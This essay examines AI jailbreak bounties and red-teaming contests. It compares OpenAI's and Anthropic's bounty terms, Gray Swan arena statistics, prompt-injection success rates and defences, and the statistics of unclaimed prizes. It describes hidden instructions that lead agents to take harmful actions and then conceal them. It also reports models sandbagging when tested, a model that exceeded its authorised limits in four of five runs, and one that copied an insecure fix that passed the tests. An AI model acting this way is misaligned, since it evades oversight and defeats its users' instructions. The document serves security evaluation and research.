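OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which began testing on 16 September, had nearly the same terms, except that the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed in April 2026 and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. It had five biology questions and no set award for answering them with several prompts. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

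Before that bounty ended, OpenAI (2026) made it an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Here are the four programmes alongside the one Anthropic runs.

| Programme | Target | Questions | Top reward | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 to the first universal jailbreak | From 29 July 2025 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 to the first | From 16 September 2025 |
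| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, biology | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 in July | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, standing | GPT-5.6 and later models | Biology; number not announced | $50,000 | No closing date |
| Anthropic, standing | Its most advanced model, with the classifiers then in service | Biology; shared with entrants only | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | No closing date |

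The changes make the bounties hard to compare, even for someone who knew the results. Cutting the list from ten questions to five makes a universal jailbreak easier to find. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would pass all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. In practice, a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the difference would be smaller. The moderation rule makes success harder. Dropping the $10,000 award also matters, because someone who answered all five GPT-5.5 questions with separate jailbreaks, as Valen Tagliabue did with Anthropic's eight in 2025, could receive only a discretionary payment.

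### No published outcome

None of OpenAI's later bounty announcements mentions the results of an earlier bounty. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports the new terms but no results. The obvious place to publish results would be the system cards, which describe OpenAI's safety testing of each new model. But the safeguards sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from June, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, don't mention the biology bounties. OpenAI may have reported an outcome elsewhere, perhaps in the card for another model.

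Outsiders can't be sure which model people are attacking now. OpenAI said in July that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after the 27th, and that it would tell its researchers about any later changes. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The programme probably now covers at least one of them, since OpenAI described it as covering GPT-5.6 "and going forward".

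It matters which model a bounty tests, because models differ greatly in how well they resist attack without help from classifiers. OpenAI tested several models, with its production safeguards switched off, on adversarial prompts written by other AI systems. On the more severe of two sets of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts were designed to beat earlier GPT models, though half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. A bounty on GPT-5.6 would mainly have tested its classifiers, while a bounty on Astra would also test the model itself.

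Jailbreak resistance doesn't always improve with each release. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted how readily two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". So even a published result for GPT-5.6 would be weak evidence about its successors.

OpenAI does publish results from other attackers. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra before its release, and OpenAI reported that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria, which required that the attack get past the policies and leave the model capable. The testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so in one respect this was a harder test of the safeguards than a bounty. But the card doesn't name the organisations or give the hours they spent. OpenAI's own automated search, which also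 had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. These jailbreaks might not have met the criteria for the private testers, or the search may have found what the testers missed because it was better equipped, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

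### What a bigger prize tells an outsider

The July announcement suggests that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the first ten weeks. Under the April terms, only the first universal jailbreak would earn the $25,000, so if someone had already won it, there would have been no prize left to raise. Yet OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 with 18 days of testing left. This is only a hint, because the July announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer says "first", so OpenAI may by then have decided to pay for more than one.

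OpenAI could have raised the prize for several reasons. It may have had no winners and wanted to attract better attackers. It may have had winners, repaired the weaknesses and expected the next jailbreak to be harder to find. Or it may have wanted to offer more than Anthropic's $35,000. Suppose an outsider initially thinks GPT-5.5 is equally likely to have been broken or unbroken, and guesses that OpenAI would raise the prize with 60% probability if the model was unbroken and 40% if it was broken. Seeing the raise should then move the outsider's estimate that the model was unbroken only from 50% to 60%.

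An outsider can learn even less from the renewal of a bounty, because a company would want people to attack the repaired system if it had bought a jailbreak and would want to keep looking if it had received none.

I don't think an outsider can do much to determine why OpenAI hasn't announced the results of its bounty. It did announce that its private testers had found nothing that met its criteria, and a similar result from the bounty would also be good news. The bounty may have found something embarrassing, or so few people may have made a serious attempt that a null result wasn't worth reporting. The people who write the system cards may also not think of the bounty as part of the evidence.

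The prize shows roughly how much OpenAI would pay to learn of a universal jailbreak. It also makes it unlikely that people were submitting valid ones every week, because in that case OpenAI could have bought plenty at the old price.

### Anthropic's standing programme

Anthropic runs its standing bounty through HackerOne and vets applicants as OpenAI does. It pays for each new universal jailbreak, and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Entrants therefore have a reason to continue after someone else succeeds, which they did not have under OpenAI's first-winner rule. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. A successful jailbreak would therefore show a weakness in a product that people are using, unlike the 2024 prototype.

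One of the programme's stated purposes is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring notices vulnerabilities. In principle, Anthropic could check its logs for each successful report to see whether its systems had flagged the attack before the participant reported it. This would help show how soon the company would learn of a jailbreak nobody reported, which bounties usually don't reveal. But bounty hunters have no need to hide, so the monitoring would probably do better against them than against someone trying to avoid notice.

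Another purpose is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. However, only accepted participants can submit reports, and someone who came across a jailbreak online may not want to apply, wait for a decision and sign an NDA just to report it.

The NDA lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, other participants' names, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may publish anything participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It published figures on four earlier campaigns, so the public gets some benefit from this right, but Anthropic alone chooses what to release.

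The company also decides what counts. Anthropic's terms say it wants substantial amounts of harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's terms call for a "true universal jailbreak" but don't give a pass mark or say who grades the answers. A company needs some discretion, because people will submit answers that meet the letter of a rule but contain nothing dangerous, as many did in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. But participants can't check how the company uses that discretion. If Anthropic tells someone that their jailbreak isn't new, for example, they can't confirm this, because everyone who might have found it earlier has promised not to talk.

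The scope of the programme is also a matter of judgment. It covers jailbreaks of the classifiers, while technical vulnerabilities, such as misconfigured systems, go to a separate reporting scheme. A software fault like the one behind the apparent universal jailbreak of 2024 could arguably fall under either. Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's decision not to count that jailbreak only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they would not know if a company made the same decision in a private programme.

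### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

The meaning of "universal" became a matter of government policy on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and to comply the company had to disable both models for all its customers. The government's letter gave no specifics. According to Anthropic's statement, much of which Willison reproduces, the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

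Anthropic argued that the method was narrow, because it amounted to asking the model to find and repair flaws in one body of code. It also said the method revealed little, because the demonstration found a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and the chief executive of Luta Security, broadly agreed. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, whom Willison quotes, reported that Anthropic had shown her the White House's report and that she said the company wasn't paying her. By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused one request about the code and complied with another, and the researchers then carried out further steps by hand. She described this as "the model working as intended" for people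 defending their systems, and wrote that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

If Moussouris is right, universality hardly matters, because the model did nothing it should have refused. Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was narrow seems to me weaker than its argument that the answers were harmless, which would hold even if the method worked everywhere. Anthropic's bounty defines a narrow jailbreak as one that depends on the specifics of a particular question or context. A request to repair code doesn't obviously depend on which code it is, so the method might have worked on many other programs, and a demonstration on a few examples can't rule this out.

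One difficulty is that the bounties had defined a "universal" jailbreak by a list of biology or weapons questions, and cybersecurity had no agreed list. OpenAI published one possible substitute two weeks later, in the preview card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added protections.

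The last figure covers only one attack that OpenAI already knew about. Still, a test like this would have helped in June. If someone had run the disputed method on a few hundred tasks, with and without the safeguards, and compared the results with GPT-5.5's, both sides could have argued about numbers instead of an adjective, and the public could have seen the results. Instead, the government's report stayed private, and the only outside reader who described it publicly had received it from Anthropic.

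### The case for secrecy and the case against

The main argument for secrecy is that others can use a published jailbreak. Publishing a universal jailbreak is especially dangerous because it also works on questions its discoverer never tried. The question list is sensitive too, since it shows what the company thinks an aspiring weapon-maker most needs to know. OpenAI withholds the scenarios behind its biology safeguards for a similar reason.

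Keeping a jailbreak secret is harder to justify after the company has fixed it. Software researchers commonly publish a flaw once the maker has repaired it, which is how others learn to avoid the same mistake. However, a software repair usually removes the flaw, whereas a classifier trained to stop one jailbreak may miss a variation on it, and other companies' models may never have received a fix. OpenAI tests systematic variations of old attacks on its new models, presumably because they sometimes work. There is a reasonable argument for a long delay before publication, but Anthropic's terms set no date after which participants may speak.

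When bounty results stay private, outsiders can't check a company's safety claims. Announcing a bounty makes the company look confident in its safeguards, but if someone breaks them, the public may never find out. A company can also mislead people by publishing selectively, without saying anything false. If it ran ten private bounties, had its safeguards broken in five and published only the other five, the public record would show five bounties and no breaks. There's no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, and Anthropic has published results where its safeguards broke as well as results where they held, but outsiders couldn't detect it if either company had.

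Secrecy also slows participants down. Attacks on the 2017 image classifiers improved partly because people published their methods, and others combined them into a standard test that exposed many weak defences. Participants under an NDA can't build on one another's work in this way, while malicious attackers are free to share what they find. Failure to break a system under an NDA is therefore weaker evidence of its safety than failure after the same number of hours in an open contest.

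### Reporting the numbers without the jailbreak

Much of what an outsider needs to judge a bounty would be of little use to an attacker. A company could publish how many people it admitted and how many made a serious attempt, their estimated hours, the model versions they attacked and when, the number of questions and the pass mark, the number of full and partial breaks, the reports it excluded and why, and how long each weakness took to repair. Anthropic's papers already give many of these figures for its campaigns, and OpenAI reported that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Neither company, then, seems to consider such figures dangerous in themselves.

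Publishing the figures would carry a small risk. An attacker who read that a universal jailbreak took 30 hours to find would learn that one exists and roughly how much effort finding it takes. But attackers would gain little, because OpenAI already says publicly that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic has published the hours that successful attackers needed.

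SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, has described a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the date it received access, 26 October 2026, and the dates of its preliminary and final findings. SecureBio says that an early version, tested with the separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of its biology tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Readers learn what kind of protection failed, when, and whether the repair worked. SecureBio was evaluating the model before release, not competing for a prize, but a bounty report could follow the same pattern.

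Published figures would still come from the company that made the safety claim. It could make them easier to trust by publishing a digest of the questions, rubrics and pass marks on the day a bounty opens, as the organisers of the 2017 digit challenge did with their secret model file. An outside auditor with access to the confidential files could then confirm that the company had not changed the rules after seeing the entries, and check the counts against the submissions. OpenAI has already shared confidential threat scenarios with selected third parties, so this wouldn't be a big change. The auditor would need to be chosen carefully, because readers who doubt the company will also doubt a checker it picked, as some presumably did when Anthropic chose Moussouris.

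## Arenas that measure how often attacks succeed

OpenAI's bounties seem to have produced no public results, and Anthropic decides what to publish about its own. Arena organisers have published more, including how many people attacked, how often they tried and how often they succeeded, for many models at once.

Gray Swan (2025), a company that sells AI security testing, ran what was then the largest such contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the main sponsor, and contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers brought the prize money to $171,800. Almost 2,000 people took part, and 161 won prizes.

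*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which participants attacked 22 models from eight developers across 44 scenarios, without knowing which model was which. Each model acted as an agent, using simulated tools to carry out tasks. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk forbidden to show one patient another's records. An attack counted as a break if it made the agent violate its rules in the way the scenario specified, for example by leaking a secret or misusing a tool. An automated grader made the first decision, and AISI staff reviewed appeals.

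Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved more than 62,000 breaks. They broke every model in every scenario.

### Three per cent of attempts, and every model

Gray Swan's figures for the separate models add up to 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 chats. The raw attack success rate was therefore 3.5%, or one break in every 29 attempts. This is compatible with a clean sweep because people tried so often. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, and each received about 1,860 attempts on average. If every attempt had an independent 3.5% chance, the chance of at least one break in n attempts would be

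1 − (1 − 0.035)^n

which reaches 95% after about 85 attempts. Participants made more than 20 times as many. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others, but the margin is wide. Even the most resistant model gave way about 37 times per scenario on average.

| Model | Breaks | Chats | Attack success rate | Chats per break | Broken in all 44 scenarios? |
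|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% | 68 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% | 24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% | 15 | Yes |
| All 22 models | 62,137 | 1,797,957 | 3.46% | 29 | Yes |

A prize for the first break in each scenario would have produced only the last column, which shows that no model was secure. The rates show that the weakest model failed more than four times as often as the strongest. Buyers can use these rates to choose between models, and developers can use them to compare this year's model with last year's.

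Counting each combination only as broken or unbroken also failed to separate the best attackers. Gray Swan ranked attackers by unique breaks, and the top five tied at 924, which is exactly 21 × 44. They had probably broken every combination that counted, so only speed could decide their order.

The 3.5% success rate comes from a mixed crowd that invented attacks during the contest. Attackers who start with proven attacks succeed much more often. After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 effective attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all of them. These attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

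The sponsoring developers received all the attacks, which they can use to train and test their next models. These attacks are probably the most valuable thing an arena produces for them, and they cost only about $2.76 in prize money per break. The public got less, because Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request, so outsiders can't look up where those products ranked.

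### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Some researchers also use the term for attacks typed directly into a chat, and the 2025 contest allowed both approaches. Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 5.7% for direct chat and 27.1% for hidden instructions. Both are above the raw 3.5%, so these averages must use a different count or weighting, but the large gap between them suggests that hidden instructions are the more serious weakness.

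A later Gray Swan contest dealt only with hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. The agents used office and shopping tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and knew which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave its user an answer that didn't mention it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

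Participants made 271,588 attempts, after the organisers removed duplicates, and achieved 8,648 breaks. The success rate was 3.2% counting trial runs, close to the earlier contest's rate, and 12.8% counting only the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for grading.

At least one attack worked against every model. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a rate of 8.5%, and broke it in all 37 scenarios that counted. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and broke it in only 13 scenarios. Nobody broke it in the other 24, so for those scenarios the arena provides no more information than an unclaimed prize would.

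CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers succeeded against every model, but at sharply different rates. It also reports that more capable models were not uniformly more secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better.

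The number of breaks against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so the participants were evidently not running out of attacks, unlike the attackers on the 2017 image leaderboards.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A successful attack on the strongest model is therefore a warning to the developers of all the others, but success against a weak model is little evidence that a strong one is vulnerable.

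The sample from Opus is small, and participants could carry an attack from one model to the next during the contest, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Attacks did not always work when repeated on the model they had originally broken, though at least half of the repeats succeeded on the Claude and GPT models. Since each attempt ran only once, some recorded breaks were partly luck, and some failures would have succeeded on a second try.

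The organisers call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single attempt, because real attackers seldom see the whole conversation or know which tools the agent has. They are right that real attackers have less access, but the claim is less convincing when it comes to skill, because the rate averages over everyone who entered and a few people produced much of the success. Four people each supplied one of the four most widely applicable families of attack, and the largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Even with less information, an expert could succeed at a rate well above the average.

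Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, since attacks become less effective as developers train against them. These scenarios will keep the test hard for models, but they will also make it difficult to tell whether models are improving. If the average attack success rate fell from 3% to 2%, the new scenarios might just be harder for attackers. Keeping a few old models in each round would help, because any change in their rates would have to come from the scenarios or the attackers.

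Companies running private bounties could copy the organisers' compromise on secrecy. Each developer receives the attacks on its own models, AISI and CAISI receive everything, and the public gets the testing software with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models.

### Defences with strong published results

An arena can also compare how often attacks succeed against the same model with and without a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. The group adapted its attacks to the defences and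 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

This work included a competition that more than 500 people entered, with prizes totalling $20,000. The seven highest scorers won $8,000, $3,500, $1,500, $600, $400, $350 and $250. The organisers also offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Anyone who found a shorter one took over that prize, so people had a reason to keep working on a challenge after someone had beaten it.

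The competitors beat every challenge, according to the paper. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, which marks the text a model should trust, and 178 on a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both defences had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks. The competitors also found 69 attacks on MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs.

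The rates from the competition are harder to interpret than the breaks. The organisers ran each task on each model with and without the defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the attack success rate was higher with the defence. With one filter, for example, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter probably doesn't make a model easier to hijack. Competitors may have developed an attack on the undefended version and reused it on the defended one, where it succeeded at once. MELON was the clearest exception, lowering the rate on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. A developer could fairly claim that MELON makes attacks much rarer, but not that it stops them.

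Five of the rates in these tables are 0.0%, two of them for GPT-5 models with no defence. This is hard to reconcile with attacks having succeeded against every target, unless the successes were so few that the rates rounded to zero or the organisers counted them differently.

Nasr and colleagues also compared people with their own search program on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares a crowd of up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety, which no single testing team has.

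### How success falls with difficulty

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day "capture the flag" contest, in which players prove that they have broken a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of those 217, 213 solved the easiest challenge, 133 solved the second hardest, and 74 solved the last, which combined several safeguards.

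Bozdemir and colleagues report that the share of active players who solved a challenge fell from about 98% on the easiest to 34% on the last. Since they define an active player as someone who solved at least one challenge, the rate on the easiest was bound to be close to 100%. The 34% also depends on the denominator, since the 74 players who solved the last challenge were 15% of those who registered and 44% of the 170 who attempted it.

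The average success rate on a hard target depends mostly on how many experts take part. All 124 players who solved at least ten challenges tried the last one, and 73 succeeded. Of the other 93 players, 46 tried it and one succeeded. Without the first group, the final challenge would have looked nearly unbreakable.

Some challenges may be impossible to solve. In a 2023 contest with $37,500 in prizes, one of the ten challenges went unsolved, so the organisers left it out of most of their analysis. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) acknowledges that it may have no solution.

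These events also become outdated quickly. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, AI agents could reliably solve several kinds of capture-the-flag task in live competitions. A solving rate from a recent event may therefore partly reflect how many players used an AI agent.

### Rates and safety claims

Like the discovery rates from Anthropic's bounties, arena rates depend on what the organisers count. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition that recorded 18,422 battles between attackers and defenders, of which 4,277, or 23%, were recorded as wins for the attackers. Leaving out 838 wins that the paper attributes to infrastructure reduces the rate to 20% and narrows the spread between the defences from 44.7 percentage points to 26.5. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a similar choice about whether to discount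 a software fault decided whether the top prize had a winner.

Organisers also have to choose whether to report the success rate per attempt or within a given number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives both for newer models. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 38%. It was lower probably because some targets are easy to attack and others resist repeated attempts. Developers can fix the easy ones first. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.0% of the time, a large improvement on the models of 2025, though the tests were different.

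As with a single prize, one successful attack disproves the claim that an agent never leaks data, but the claim can't be confirmed by any number of failed attacks. Even a low success rate can mean frequent leaks. If an office agent reads 10,000 messages a day, 1% of them are hostile, and 0.5% of those attacks work, it will leak data about once every two days.

The models in an arena also differ somewhat from the products people use. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch off the classifiers that some normally run alongside their models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. This made the comparison between models fairer but the results less relevant to any one company's service. The researchers warn against treating the attack success rates as measures of security in deployment.

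An arena is better suited to claims about how often attacks succeed. If a developer claimed that attacks succeed half as often against its new model as against the old one, an organiser could test this by having the same people attack both models, under disguised names, in the same scenarios. Developers seldom make such claims before a contest.

### Claims about a model's own conduct

The contests described so far tested what people can make a model do. Developers also make claims about what a model does without such pressure, for example that it does not deceive its users. On 5 August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and opened a $500,000 challenge on the competition site Kaggle. OpenAI asked entrants to find previously unknown failures, including deception, sabotage and reward hacking, which means scoring well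 on a task without doing what it was meant to require.

OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge gave teams of up to five people 21 days, and a panel from OpenAI and other laboratories would award $50,000 to each of the ten best entries, according to Turkmenportal. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. Holistic AI (2025) and University College London won one of the ten prizes. They compared attacks on the model alone with attacks on an agent built around it.

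Under this design, no prize could go unclaimed, because the panel was to reward the ten best reports however serious they were. The challenge also could not measure how often attacks succeed, because entrants chose their own tests. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that the challenge rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, so a well-known failure would have earned nothing even if it happened every day. One advantage is that the weights are public, so anyone can rerun an entry, which outsiders can't do with a private bounty. But OpenAI can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the findings mainly help later models.

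Several of the entries that their makers described publicly were about getting past the model's safeguards. One entrant's report on Ready Tensor lists deception among its findings and describes a willingness to take part in deception "when prompted". That is a failure to refuse, and weak evidence that the model would deceive anyone on its own initiative. The finding in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that earned ndurner an honourable mention may come closest to a claim about the model's conduct. It concerned sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, when the model seems to recognise a test.

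Attackers change the behaviour they are trying to observe. Their pressure is part of the test in a jailbreak contest, which measures whether the model goes along with an attacker's bad intention. It makes the result of an honesty test ambiguous, however, because a model that lies after an hour of coaxing may be playing a role. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that, under certain prompts, discussed behaving differently when nobody was monitoring it. The paper does not infer a hidden intention from one transcript, but treats the behaviour as serious because similar prompts produced it again.

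Repeated tests under controlled conditions provide better and more specific evidence than most contest entries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which a model called Beam could finish each task honestly or by crossing a declared line. In one hacking exercise, Beam stayed within its authorised limits in all five runs when it could solve the exercise without exceeding them. When it could finish only by exceeding them, it did so in four out of five runs.

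However, a model that crossed the line 30% of the time would still have a 17% chance of never doing so in five runs. In six of the 44 runs on another task, Beam copied an insecure fix that passed the tests. Public challenges are probably most useful here for finding situations testers had not thought of, which someone can then run a few hundred times with nobody pushing the model in either direction.

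## What can be concluded when a prize goes unclaimed

Attackers in an arena usually succeed, so its organisers can report success rates. When nobody wins a one-off prize, the organiser can report only that nobody won, which can happen even with a very weak target. In the mid-1980s the designers of FEAL, an encryption algorithm, published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, yet Bruce Schneier (1998) reported in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that cryptographers had broken FEAL repeatedly, by several methods, and that everyone agreed it was badly flawed. Unlike the contestants, who had to recover one particular text, the cryptographers could look for any weakness.

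### Whether the test would have caught the flaw

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The claim must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed. An unclaimed prize always meets the first condition, because the developer said nobody would succeed. But FEAL's contest was not a severe test, since the algorithm survived it despite being weak.

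Mayo builds on Popper's idea of corroboration but rejects the interpretation that a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough. A company can recruit hundreds of attackers in good faith and still run a test that would have missed a flaw even if there was one.

How severely a bounty tests a safety claim also depends on the exact claim. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, 183 active participants spent about 26 hours each attacking the classifiers. If an experienced jailbreaker could have found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, one of the participants almost certainly would have. The bounty was therefore a severe test of the claim that no universal jailbreak was that easy to find, but a much weaker test of the claim that none existed.

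Mayo discusses a similar confusion using swans. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the claim that 90% of swans are white fits the evidence far better than that hypothesis. But one bird hardly tests the 90% figure. A developer who compares "secure" only with "easily broken" makes the same mistake, because an unclaimed prize may rule out an easy break but provide almost no evidence against a difficult one.

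### What silence does to the probability of a break

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes between seeking well-tested claims and seeking probable ones. A developer deciding whether to release a model may still want a probability. Bayes' rule can provide one, but only if the developer starts with an estimate from before the contest.

Let p be the probability, before the contest, that a reachable break exists, meaning one that somebody with the permitted access could find. Let q be the chance that this attacker pool would have found and reported it if it existed. There are two ways for the contest to end without a winner. Either a break exists and nobody reported it, which has probability p(1 − q), or no break exists, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a break exists, given that nobody claimed the prize, is therefore

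p(1 − q) / ( p(1 − q) + 1 − p )

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, for example, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. The table gives the result for other values. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured p or q for any of these contests.

| Probability of a break before the contest (p) | After silence, if q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
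| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

An unclaimed prize multiplies the odds that a break exists by 1 − q, where q is the probability that the participants would report a break if there were one. If the prior probability of a break, p, is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. With q at 0.9, an unclaimed prize lowers them to 0.9 to 1. To get the probability of a break below 5%, q would have to be above 99.4%.

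The record so far suggests a high starting value for the probability that a break exists. Gray Swan's contestants broke all 22 models they attacked in 2025, and Xander Davies said that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tested. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. If 0.99 is a fair starting value, even an excellent contest with no winner leaves a 91% chance that a break exists. An unclaimed prize would then be weak evidence that a system is unbreakable, and a developer would do better to claim that breaks are rare or take a lot of work.

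Mayo argues that Bayes factor tests, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, ignore how people selected the data. Selection could easily matter when a prize goes unclaimed. Suppose a developer runs a contest on each of ten versions of a safeguard, all of them breakable, and each contest has a 90% chance of finding the break. The chance that at least one version survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer that announces only the survivors would therefore probably have a success to report even though every version was weak.

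With p = 0.9, the formula above gives 0.47 for the surviving version whether or not the other nine contests took place. Because the versions are so alike, it seems right to raise p for the tenth after the first nine failed, but outsiders can make this correction only if the developer tells them about the failures.

### The rule of three

Claims that breaks are rare are easier to support, and they don't require a value for p. Assume that attackers find breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in n hours is (1 − λ)^n, which is close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The rate at which this chance falls to 5% is given by

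e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If n independent attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the attackers would have found at least one break more than 95% of the time. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below 3/n has passed with a severity of 95%.

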